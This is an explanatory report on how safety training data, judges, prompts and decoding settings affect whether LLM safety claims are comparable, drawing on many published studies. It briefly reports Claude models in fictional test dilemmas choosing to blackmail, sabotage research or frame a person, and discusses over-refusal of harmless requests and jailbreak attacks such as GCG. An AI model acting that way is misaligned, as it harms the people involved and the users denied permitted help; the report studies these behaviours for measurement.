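# Which properties of safety training data must be disclosed for safety claims to be comparable

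## Safety claims, safety training data and comparability

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this further training uses safety training data, which are examples that teach the model to refuse or safely handle harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. A safety claim is a statement by the developers or outside researchers, usually including a number, about how safely a model behaves or how much a method or dataset improved its safety.

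Two safety claims are comparable if the difference between their numbers comes from what the claims are about, not from something neither team mentioned. Teams tend to leave out a lot. Two teams can both report training on 1,000 safety examples even if one team's examples came from paid workers and the other's from a chatbot, or if the teams disagreed about what counts as harmful.

### One prompt, followed through

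Suppose a developer wants a small model to stop helping people hurt animals. The developer writes the harmful prompt "How do I kill my neighbour's dog without anyone finding out?" and pairs it with a target response, which is the answer the model should learn to give. In this case, the target response is a short refusal, perhaps with a suggestion about whom to call if the barking is the problem.

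A model trained only on such pairs could learn to refuse whenever "kill" and "dog" appear together. So the developer adds a look-alike benign prompt, a harmless prompt written to resemble a harmful one: "How do I kill the fleas on my neighbour's dog?" Its target response is ordinary advice about flea treatment.

Both pairs go into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. For each pair, the training program computes how probable the model finds the target response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the probability rises. For a prompt *x* and a target response of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the program tries to make this sum small:

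−[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)]

The formula has no term for harm. The model is trained only on prompts and the text that should follow them, so whoever chose the prompts and wrote the responses determined what it can learn about the difference between dogs and fleas.

The developer can also build preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For the flea question, the advice is better than an apologetic refusal; for the dog question, the refusal is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from before the training, so that the model does not drift too far from it. Unlike SFT, which only gives the model responses to imitate,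 preference pairs also include responses to move away from.

An older method uses preference pairs to make a model safer through reinforcement learning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had paid workers choose between two responses at each step of a conversation. The researchers then trained a second model to predict these choices and used its scores as rewards. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and for the harmlessness data, workers picked the *more harmful* response in order to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. Users of the data need to know this, because a worker's choice marks the better response in the helpfulness data but the worse one in the harmlessness data.

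A published SFT study closely resembles the invented case. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, which they then reviewed by hand. A model that writes the prompts or responses in a dataset is called its generator model. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 general-purpose instructions and fine-tuned three open models on the result.

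### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. A lower ASR indicates a safer model. A judge, which can be a person, a model or a simple rule, decides which answers are harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function J that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. With one response per prompt, the ASR is the mean of J over all the prompts. The prompts may be plain requests or adversarial ones, which are disguised or reworded to get past a refusal.

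A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but it also refuses harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal. A model that answers everything has no over-refusal, so a useless model can score perfectly on either measure.

The experiment by Bianchi and colleagues shows that making a model's responses less harmful can also make it over-cautious. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to the 20,000 general ones made responses to harmful prompts much less harmful, without reducing general ability on standard benchmarks. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts, including ones about killing weeds and killing time. A reader who saw only the harmfulness scores would have had no reason to stop at 1,000. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that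 the training set had too few benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, the same problem as in the flea example.

Combining the two rates into one score doesn't help either. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, reports the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful prompts, the refusal rate on harmless ones, and the average of the two. A model that refuses everything averages 50 (ASR 0, refusals 100), and so does a model that refuses nothing. The separate rates are therefore more useful for comparing models.

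### Claims about models, methods and data

Some safety claims, such as "it refuses 98% of these prompts", describe a finished model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with single harmful prompts in seven languages. It reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm, along with over-refusal on harmless prompts. Anthropic ran each model twice, once through the programming interface (API) with no system prompt and once on the claude.ai website, where the company's standing instructions to the model apply.

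| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1 scores 1.67 points less safe than Opus 5 on the API but about a point safer on the website, even though each model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are the same in both places. So even the simplest kind of safety claim applies to a model together with its instructions. Whether "Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5" is true depends on those instructions, which a press summary would leave out.

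Other claims are that one method works better than another. These comparisons need the same starting model and the same data on both sides, because otherwise the data may explain the difference. Claims about methods are often hard to separate from claims about data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* keeps the harmful examples the same across settings and changes the benign part of the training set, which is either a general instruction collection called Alpaca or harmless prompts matched to whatever sets off refusals. The paper presents this as a mitigation method, but its claim is just as much about a dataset.

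Claims about data have the form "this dataset made the model safer". For example, Bianchi and colleagues report that adding about 3% safety examples substantially improves safety. That result doesn't show which property of the examples mattered. They also tested one property, phrasing, by training some models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often, even though both datasets had the same number of examples and covered the same topics.

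### Is a shared test enough?

A serious objection to asking about training data, at least for finished models, is that users can test the models directly. A school choosing between two assistants can write 300 prompts of the kind its pupils might type, send them to both, and have one person grade the answers. The results describe the two models whatever data they were trained on, so the school seems to have no need to know about that data. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their data private, and some safety data are dangerous to publish.

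Some safety claims do not depend on training data. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, which summarise what happened in a particular set of trials, from inferential claims, which generalise beyond those trials, and evaluative claims, which call one system safer or one method better. "Assistant A gave fewer harmful answers to our 300 prompts" is descriptive, and no disclosure about training data could overturn it. But most people who publish a safety number mean that the model is safer. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, that claim requires that the quantities behind the two numbers can be meaningfully compared and that the numbers are valid measurements of them.

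Training data matter when a score on these prompts is used to predict behaviour on other prompts. If a developer trained on the test, or on close variants of it, the score is no longer evidence of that wider behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such training can lower a test's misbehaviour rate. The test put Claude models into fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers generated scenarios with a similar structure, and training on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well cut the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of that data cut it to about 1%.

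But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The team then tried a much smaller dataset of ordinary conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. This dataset produced the same improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. A buyer who ran only the dilemma test would have seen no difference between the two models, and would have needed to know about their training data to tell which low score to rely on. The reasoning carries over to other safety claims, but the effect sizes may not, because these experiments concern misconduct by the model itself rather than refusal of harmful requests, and they come from one company's models.

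The school could reply that its 300 prompts are new and private, so nobody can have trained on them. That answers the overlap problem well, but the school still can't explain the result, so it has little basis for guessing what will happen when next year's pupils phrase things differently.

Outsiders also often can't run the same test. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues looked at the publications behind 29 leading model releases as of July 2024. Sixteen reported safety figures, and 11 of those relied on undisclosed test data. Tests can change even within one company. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of routine updates to the evaluations.

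### A rule for deciding what to disclose

No dataset comes with a complete history, and a demand to disclose everything would in practice be ignored. A narrower rule is needed. The one that the following sections rely on is a proposal, not an established standard:

*A property must be disclosed if changing it within the range found in practice, all else fixed, can move the result by as much as the difference being claimed.*

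Let *r*(*p*) be the result when the property has the value *p* and nothing else changes, *R* the range of values found in real datasets, and Δ the claimed difference. The property needs to be disclosed if |*r*(*p*) − *r*(*p*′)| ≥ Δ for some *p* and *p*′ in *R*.

Any property matters if it is varied far enough, so the restriction to practice excludes unrealistic comparisons, such as one between a dataset with no safety examples and one with 500. "All else fixed" is needed because the same data can have different effects in different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The two could still end up with different values. If a comparison changes both the dataset and the starting model, readers cannot tell which one caused the difference in results.

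The advice dataset built by Kutasov and colleagues illustrates the rule, because they ran ablations on it (an ablation removes or changes one component and keeps the rest fixed). Claude drafted and revised each prompt, wrote a response, and then rewrote the response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. With every step in place, the misbehaviour rate was about 1%. Without the prompt revision it was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting it was 19%. If another team claims that its dataset does ten points better or worse than this one, the rewriting step has to be disclosed, because that step alone changes the rate by about 18 points. The prompt revision can be left out without misleading anyone, since it had no clear effect on the rate.

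So the smaller the claimed difference, the more properties must be disclosed. For the 1.67 points between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the list would be very long. For some small differences, disclosure may not help, because repeating the same training with a different random seed can change a result by more than the claimed difference. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a median spread of 5 points in harmful compliance across three seeds, and a largest spread of 26.

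The rule is best treated as a minimum, because it can miss properties that matter. It applies to properties one at a time, so it would not require disclosing two properties worth six points each, even though together they could cancel a ten-point difference. Read strictly, it would also not require disclosing the rewriting step for a claim about the whole fall from 22% to 1%, because the step's 18-point effect is smaller than the 21-point fall, even though nearly all of the benefit disappears without it. The rule can't be applied where nobody has varied a property on its own, and disclosing the property is safer in that case.

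### What a reader can recover from released data

Disclosure matters most for facts that nobody can reconstruct. Anyone with the files can count the examples and the turns in each conversation, and calculate the share of responses that are refusals. They can also see whether prompts are questions or instructions, a difference that mattered to Bianchi and colleagues. If these facts are not reported, readers can recover them in an afternoon.

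The generator model is harder to identify from the data. A stock phrase such as "as an AI language model" suggests a family of chatbots but not the version, and rewriting by a second model would obscure even that. The generator's instructions can be missing from the data entirely. Kutasov and colleagues improved their responses by adding guidance to the system prompt during generation, then deleted it before training, so the finished transcripts show the effect of the guidance but not its wording.

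Discarded examples leave the least evidence in the finished dataset. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a filter for benign prompts that look like harmful ones. The model answers each prompt four times, and the prompt is discarded if all four answers are refusals. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this removes 9% of prompts. The model refused only 17.5% of the time overall, so if refusals had fallen evenly across prompts, four in a row would have happened about once in a thousand. The discarded prompts must therefore be mostly ones that this model refuses repeatedly, where over-refusal is worst, and the filtered dataset does not show that they were removed.

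Occasionally the information to be disclosed never existed. Bai and colleagues chose not to define "harmless" and mostly let their workers interpret it, so the definition behind that dataset exists only in the workers' thousands of separate choices. Anyone documenting the dataset can still record that there was no written definition, and who the workers were.

All of this assumes that the training data is available to inspect. Of the 144 open safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued up to December 2024, only six consisted of good example conversations made specifically for training, and most of the rest were tests. For commercial models, the training data is usually unavailable. In the training data section of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic mentions "synthetic data generated by other models", along with deduplication and filtering, but does not name the models or say how many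 of the examples concerned safety. The card does not even give the number of turns in a conversation.

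## Checking that results were measured alike

Even with full documentation of the training data, readers can't explain a gap between two results that were measured differently. An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the prompts, how answers are sampled from the model, and the judge that scores them. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model stays the same.

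### Two judges, opposite rankings

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six small open models on preference pairs from several sources. They tested each model on the first 100 harmful requests in a public collection called AdvBench and scored the results in two ways. The first was keyword matching, a simple rule that counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. For the second, the OpenAI model GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta:

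| Source of the preference pairs | ASR by keywords | ASR by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| A pool of 11 models | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| The original human-labelled dataset | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o (better response) and Llama-2-7B (worse response) | 0.64 | 0.53 |

By keywords, the pool of 11 models gave the safest result and the self-generated data gave the worst of these four. By GPT-4o's ratings, the self-generated data was best. The models and prompts were the same in both columns, so the choice of judge reversed the ranking. The same reversal appears in five of the six models, and in the sixth the two datasets tie on keywords. (For three of the six, the gap by GPT-4o's ratings is only two or three points.)

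Two answers in Wang and colleagues' paper suggest a reason. Asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the model trained on the pool began "Sorry, but I can't complete this task." The model trained on its own responses called the request "not appropriate for this platform" and added "We cannot provide any assistance". Both refused, but a keyword list built around "sorry" and "I cannot" would count the first answer as a refusal and could miss the second. In the most extreme case, one version of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had an ASR of 0.89 when scored by keywords and 0.03 when scored by GPT-4o.

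This error is a particular problem when comparing datasets, because models learn their refusal phrases from the training data, so a keyword score mixes a dataset's safety with its style. Reading the flagged answers is an easy check. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) did this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* for a small Brazilian Portuguese model tested on 218 harmful requests. Their refusal-matching rule flagged six answers as failures, but four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was real compliance.

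### Models as judges

A capable judge model can recognise a refusal however it is phrased, but its verdicts can depend on how its instructions are worded, so naming the model is not enough to make two results comparable. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' answers to 400 prompts from HarmBench, another public collection. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that Sonnet marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

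DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under all twelve versions, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Most of the change came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful rate shifted by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. The exact wording probably matters less for a test without copyright prompts, though a five-point shift can still change the result of a close comparison.

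Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't tell which version was most accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, collected 6,642 human labels of answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. It then tested four automated judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges often did little better. HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised prompts, and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and still wrong.

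The title overstates the result for ordinary testing. People labelled only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had marked harmful, so the study left out most of the plain refusals that any judge should get right. It also didn't test GPT-4o, the judge that Wang and colleagues used. But the study does give good reason to distrust small judges on adversarial prompts, where their accuracy depended on which model wrote the answer.

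Errors of that kind can create an apparent difference between two models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two common judges on about 5.3 million answers and got ASRs that differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models. They also reanalyzed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human labels put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge underrated both models, but Claude by much more.

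A judge model may also refuse to score some answers. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score answers on a Portuguese benchmark with six safety items. On two of them, Claude refused to give a score, whatever the answer was. The programming interface returns such a refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the software averaged the other four items. The researchers found the same gap in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used this benchmark. Comparisons within the project were still fair because every model lost the same two items. But if another team's judge had scored all six, the two teams' averages would have covered different items without either team knowing.

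### Prompts and attacks

Two developers often have no test in common. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets and called current evaluation practice "highly idiosyncratic". Across the 29 model releases they checked, developers reported results on only 14 open datasets, and used six of those only once. TruthfulQA was the most popular, appearing in eight releases. It tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, so it is a poor measure of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

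Two studies can name the same dataset but test models on different prompts from it. Beyer and colleagues report that most datasets contain between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them further, to as few as 40, without documenting which prompts they kept. The prompts also tend to be short, repetitive and in English. Not every developer would want a model to refuse some of them, such as questions about drugs.

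The next stage is the attack, if the test uses one. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across several setups that a careful researcher might choose, which differed in details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the ASR to 47%. On an older Llama model, mishandling one whitespace token lowered it from 91% to 63%.

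Bugs like that make a model look safer than it is, and so do weak attacks. Beyer and colleagues found that papers rarely compare attacks using equal resources, and that few papers on defences report over-refusal alongside safety.

### Decoding and repeated attempts

Decoding settings determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Beyer and colleagues note that most safety tests use greedy decoding, while real chatbots usually use sampling.

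Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the answer's label (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the usual label for its prompt 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

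These changes partly cancel out when a team averages over many prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average ASR with one answer per prompt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures. A mismatch in temperature therefore matters more for claims about particular prompts than for an overall rate.

The number of attempts matters far more. Some teams count an attack as successful if any of *k* attempts works. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success is

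1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in 50 independent attempts is about 64%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would give the same 64% for a model that never produced a harmful answer, if its errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks tested. When the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest result.

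The length limit on answers is another of these settings. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of answers, and they reran all five models in their comparison with a limit of 1,024.

### Sampling error with 100 prompts

A rate measured on 100 prompts would come out differently on another 100 of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

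√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

After training on their own responses, Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 0.10 and the newer Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 0.16, as rated by GPT-4o. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0009 + 0.00134), or about 0.047. The difference of 0.06 is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Reaching that threshold with the same two rates would take about 240 prompts per model.

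By comparison, the two Llama-2-7B models are at 0.10 and 0.53, the first trained on its own responses and the second on pairs that included GPT-4o's responses. That difference is more than seven standard errors, so 100 prompts are more than enough to detect it. The reversal between judges is also hard to explain by chance, since the pool of 11 models leads by 3.5 standard errors on keywords and trails by 2.8 on GPT-4o's ratings.

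The formula treats the two samples as independent, as if each model had answered its own random set of prompts, but all the models answered the same 100. In such cases Miller recommends working with the difference on each prompt, which is more precise because the same prompts tend to be hard for different models. The overall rates don't show which prompts each model failed on, but if Llama-3.1-8B failed on the same ten as Llama-2-7B and on six others, the difference would be 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.3.

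Equal refusal counts can also hide differences in which prompts models refuse. Menezes and colleagues found that their model and a rival each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, with no prompt in common.

The formula also becomes unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that with fewer than a few hundred prompts, its error bars are usually too narrow. They can also include impossible values. For an ASR of 1% on 100 prompts, the usual 95% interval runs from about −1% to 3%. Menezes and colleagues used a Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. Their model gave safe answers to 97.2% of the 218 harmful prompts, with an interval from 94.1% to 98.7%.

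### In defence of rough tests

Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model queries per prompt, so larger tests would shut out researchers with little computing power. Small tests are quick, and are enough when the effect is large. Language is ambiguous, so a perfectly objective judge may never exist, and automated judges are the only practical option at scale. Image generation advanced rapidly even though researchers criticised its measures as biased. If models learn to behave well only when they are being tested, researchers might do better to study the models' internal workings than to refine tests of their answers.

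The argument about large effects is right, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 is an example of such an effect. The argument from progress is weaker here. A field can advance with noisy measurements because later work corrects mistakes, but someone choosing between two datasets now has only the two numbers. Rough tests are good enough for finding promising methods, but they can't support a claim that one dataset is six points safer than another.

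### What must match

Some mismatches are cheap to fix. If both teams have released their models' answers, anyone can score both sets with one judge. Different prompts or decoding settings mean running the models again. Before looking at the training data, a reader should check that the two results share:

- the same prompts, including any subset, and for adversarial prompts the same attack, software and effort;
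- the same system prompt, conversation template and numerical precision;
- the same temperature, length limit, number of attempts and rule for counting a success;
- the same judge, with the same instructions, cutoff for "harmful" and treatment of answers it did not score;
- enough prompts for the claimed difference to exceed the sampling error, with results for each prompt if possible.

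## Which model wrote the responses

When two results share their prompts, settings and judge, a remaining gap can come from the training data. The source of the responses varies widely between datasets. Wang and colleagues report that a single 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, while 17 models wrote those in UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection, and 20 wrote those in Chatbot Arena. Responses labeled by people may still be written by models. In SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, people chose between responses that several related chatbots had written.

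### Seven sources for the same 10,000 prompts

The study by Wang and colleagues, whose two judges ranked the same models in opposite orders, is also the most direct test of whether it matters which model wrote the responses. The team fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then took 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF and built preference pairs for them in seven ways, varying the source of the chosen and rejected responses.

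In some versions, a reward model (a model that scores responses) picked the best and worst of several candidates. In others, the ranking depended only on which model wrote each response. For instance, GPT-4o's response always counted as better than the trained model's own. Every set of pairs then went through the same DPO training. The table gives the ASR on 100 harmful prompts, as rated by GPT-4o.

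| Better response from | Worse response from | Order decided by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The trained model | Reward model | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| A pool of 11 models | The same pool | Reward model | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SafeRLHF | SafeRLHF | People | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| A pool of 6 models | The same pool | Reward model | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
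| GPT-4o | The trained model | Source alone | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Larger open models | The trained model | Source alone | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| SafeRLHF (preferred response) | The trained model | Source alone | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Pairs made entirely of the model's own responses gave the lowest ASR for all six models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between its own responses and the pool of 11 is 2.4 standard errors. The team reports the same pattern with 10,000 prompts from Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data.

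Wang and colleagues tested general ability on a separate set of models, trained on pairs for general-purpose prompts from UltraFeedback. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five standard benchmarks stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 whatever the source of the pairs. Mixing sources therefore seems to do little harm in general training, but it is unclear whether the safety-trained models in the table kept their general abilities. The team also didn't report over-refusal, which could account for some of the low ASRs.

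### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues think that the models learned to recognise a writing style instead of learning what is harmful. The DPO formula makes this possible. For a prompt *x* with a better response *b* and a worse response *w*, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ( β [ log (*p*(*b* | *x*) / *p*₀(*b* | *x*)) − log (*p*(*w* | *x*) / *p*₀(*w* | *x*)) ] )

Here *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is the frozen copy, β is a constant (0.1 in this study), and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The quantity shrinks as the model makes *b* more probable and *w* less probable, whatever the reason. If GPT-4o wrote every better response and Llama wrote every worse one, Llama can reduce the quantity by sounding more like GPT-4o, and this works equally well on the question about killing a dog and the question about killing fleas.

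Two observations fit this explanation. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the better response in each pair, but it declined slowly when the model being trained wrote both. The team also trained a linear classifier, a simple model that separates two groups with one flat boundary, to tell better responses from worse ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for better and worse responses overlapped in the self-generated pairs.

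But easy separation can't fully explain the results. Across all the models and datasets, pairs that were moderately easy to separate gave the lowest ASRs. Pairs that the classifier could barely separate gave higher ASRs, perhaps because their labels carried too little information about safety.

The team then tried to find and remove the stylistic cue, using the pairs in the table's last row, which had an ASR of 0.51. Matching the average length of the two halves gave 0.49, removing leftover formatting such as stray "User:" labels gave 0.60, and keeping only pairs whose halves GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53. With 100 test prompts, none of these changes is distinguishable from chance. If style is the cause, nobody has yet identified which part of it is responsible.

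### Generator or labelling?

Those three repairs would not have addressed another possible cause. In the table's last three rows, nobody checked whether the "better" response was better. The models had already been through safety training, so some of their own responses must have been sound refusals. Where such a refusal was used as the worse response in a pair, DPO trained the model away from it.

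One comparison within the experiment supports this suspicion. Two of the seven sets use the same better responses, the ones that people preferred in SafeRLHF. The average ASR was 0.26 when the worse responses were the ones people had rejected, and 0.57 when they were unchecked responses from the trained model. This comparison can't settle the matter either, because the worse responses differed both in which model wrote them and in whether people had judged them.

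The missing experiment would pair GPT-4o's responses with the trained model's own and have a reward model rank the two responses in each pair. Wang and colleagues mention this version in their methods but report no results for it.

The three sets that used a reward model give a fairer estimate of the generator's effect. Their average ASRs were 0.14 for the model's own responses, 0.22 for the pool of 11 and 0.28 for the pool of 6. With the labelling method held constant, using a pool instead of the model's own responses raised the average by 8 to 14 points. The gap of about 40 points between the best and worst sets reflects differences in both generator and labelling, so a claim that GPT-4o's responses are bad for safety shouldn't rest on it.

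### Without a worse half

SFT doesn't train on pairs of better and worse responses, so the shortcut in DPO can't arise in the same way. Another model's responses can work well in SFT, as GPT-3.5-turbo's did for Bianchi and colleagues.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) directly varied which model wrote the SFT responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, on 1,000 responses to harmful requests and 100 to harmless ones. The models that generated the responses wrote both the reasoning and the answer. The team either gave them no special guidance, told them to look for risks and refuse at once, or told them to reason briefly about safety.

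| Guidance | Generator | Average ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 2.7% |
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 8.0% |
| Refuse at once | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Refuse at once | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Reason briefly | GPT-4o | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Reason briefly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the generator "can slightly influence" the two rates. "Slightly" is fair compared with the effect of the guidance, which cut the ASR by 31 points when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses both with and without it. But the word is misleading for anyone comparing two datasets, because changing the generator doubled the ASR under two of the three instructions. Which generator looked better also depended on the guidance, since DeepSeek-R1's responses gave the less safe model without it and the safer one with it.

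These figures are imprecise because each ASR comes from only 150 attempts, with 50 harmful questions asked plainly and under two kinds of attack. The difference between 6.7% and 14.7% is 10 successes versus 22, or about 2.3 standard errors if the attempts were independent. Because they reuse the same 50 questions, they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Eight points is still a reasonable guess at the size of the effect, and many published improvements are smaller.

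### Are a model's own responses better?

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give a mathematical reason to prefer self-generated data. Let *p* be the model's distribution over possible responses to a prompt, α the share of those responses that pass a safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of the ones that pass. Let *r* be any other source whose responses all pass the filter. The KL divergence, written KL(*r* ‖ *p*), measures how far *r* lies from *p* and is zero when they match. Then

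KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

The first term is the same for every source. The second is zero only if *r* equals *p*⁺, so the model's own filtered responses require the smallest change to the model. A smaller change should disturb the model's other abilities less, but it doesn't guarantee a safe model, as Lee and colleagues point out.

Their experiments mostly support the part of the claim about other abilities. They had two small reasoning models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, write safety data for each other. They scored safety as the average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Qwen's data cut the DeepSeek model's score by 14.3 points, while the DeepSeek model's own data had cut it by about 8. Here, training on another model's responses made the DeepSeek model safer than training on its own, the opposite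 of what Wang and colleagues found with preference pairs. However, training on the DeepSeek model's data lowered Qwen's reasoning score by 22.6 points.

"Self-generated" can also describe very different datasets. To get refusals from a model that tended to comply, Lee and colleagues told it that the coming prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then left this instruction out of the training data. Training on this data lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score from 19.6 to 4.5, where lower is safer. When they dropped the instruction and kept only prompts that the model answered safely five times out of five, the score was 21.3, slightly worse than before training. The filtering changed along with the instruction, so the difference can't be attributed to the instruction alone. But Qwen3-8B wrote both datasets, so naming the generator would not distinguish them.

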